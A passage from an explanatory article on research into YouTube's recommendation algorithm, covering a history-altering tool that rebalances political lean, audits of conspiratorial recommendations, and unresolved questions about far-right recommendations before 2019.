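Haroon and colleagues designed a tool that doesn't need YouTube's cooperation, because it changes the viewer's history instead of the recommendation graph. When it detects a political lean in the recommendations, it plays extra videos in the background while the viewer isn't using YouTube. A reinforcement-learning model, trained by trial and error, picks the kind of video expected to best correct the lean.

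The tool made recommendations more balanced on average, but it was less effective for right-leaning users. The later experiment, which played news in a hidden tab, used the same basic idea and showed that such changes in recommendations can affect what real people watch.

The tool has two weaknesses as a remedy for extremism. It corrects only political slant, so a pick-up artist's videos could stay on a politically balanced homepage. It also depends on people choosing to install it, and a committed viewer of white nationalist videos has little reason to.

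### Was the accusation wrong, or did YouTube fix the problem?

The milder findings after 2019 don't establish that the early critics were wrong or that YouTube fixed the problem. For conspiracy theories, the critics had a point. In late 2018, Faddoul and colleagues found that nearly one in ten of the recommendations they collected beside news and information videos was conspiratorial. They used a browser with no history, so past viewing could not have prompted these recommendations. YouTube then substantially reduced such recommendations but did not eliminate them.

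The evidence on far-right videos is consistent with at least three accounts of what happened. YouTube may often have recommended Alt-right videos to newcomers until it demoted them in 2019. It may instead have kept recommending them until it banned the channels. Or such recommendations may always have been rare, and critics may have generalised from unusual cases. The Nielsen browsing records give the third account some support, since they begin in 2016 and show no drift towards far-right videos within a session, but they don't show which videos YouTube recommended.

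A new audit can't settle whether YouTube's changes reduced these recommendations, because nobody can now crawl the site as it was in 2017. The company's logs of what it recommended at the time could settle it, if they still exist. Researchers could apply for the logs under the Digital Services Act, but they would have to show why such old records matter to current risks in the European Union.
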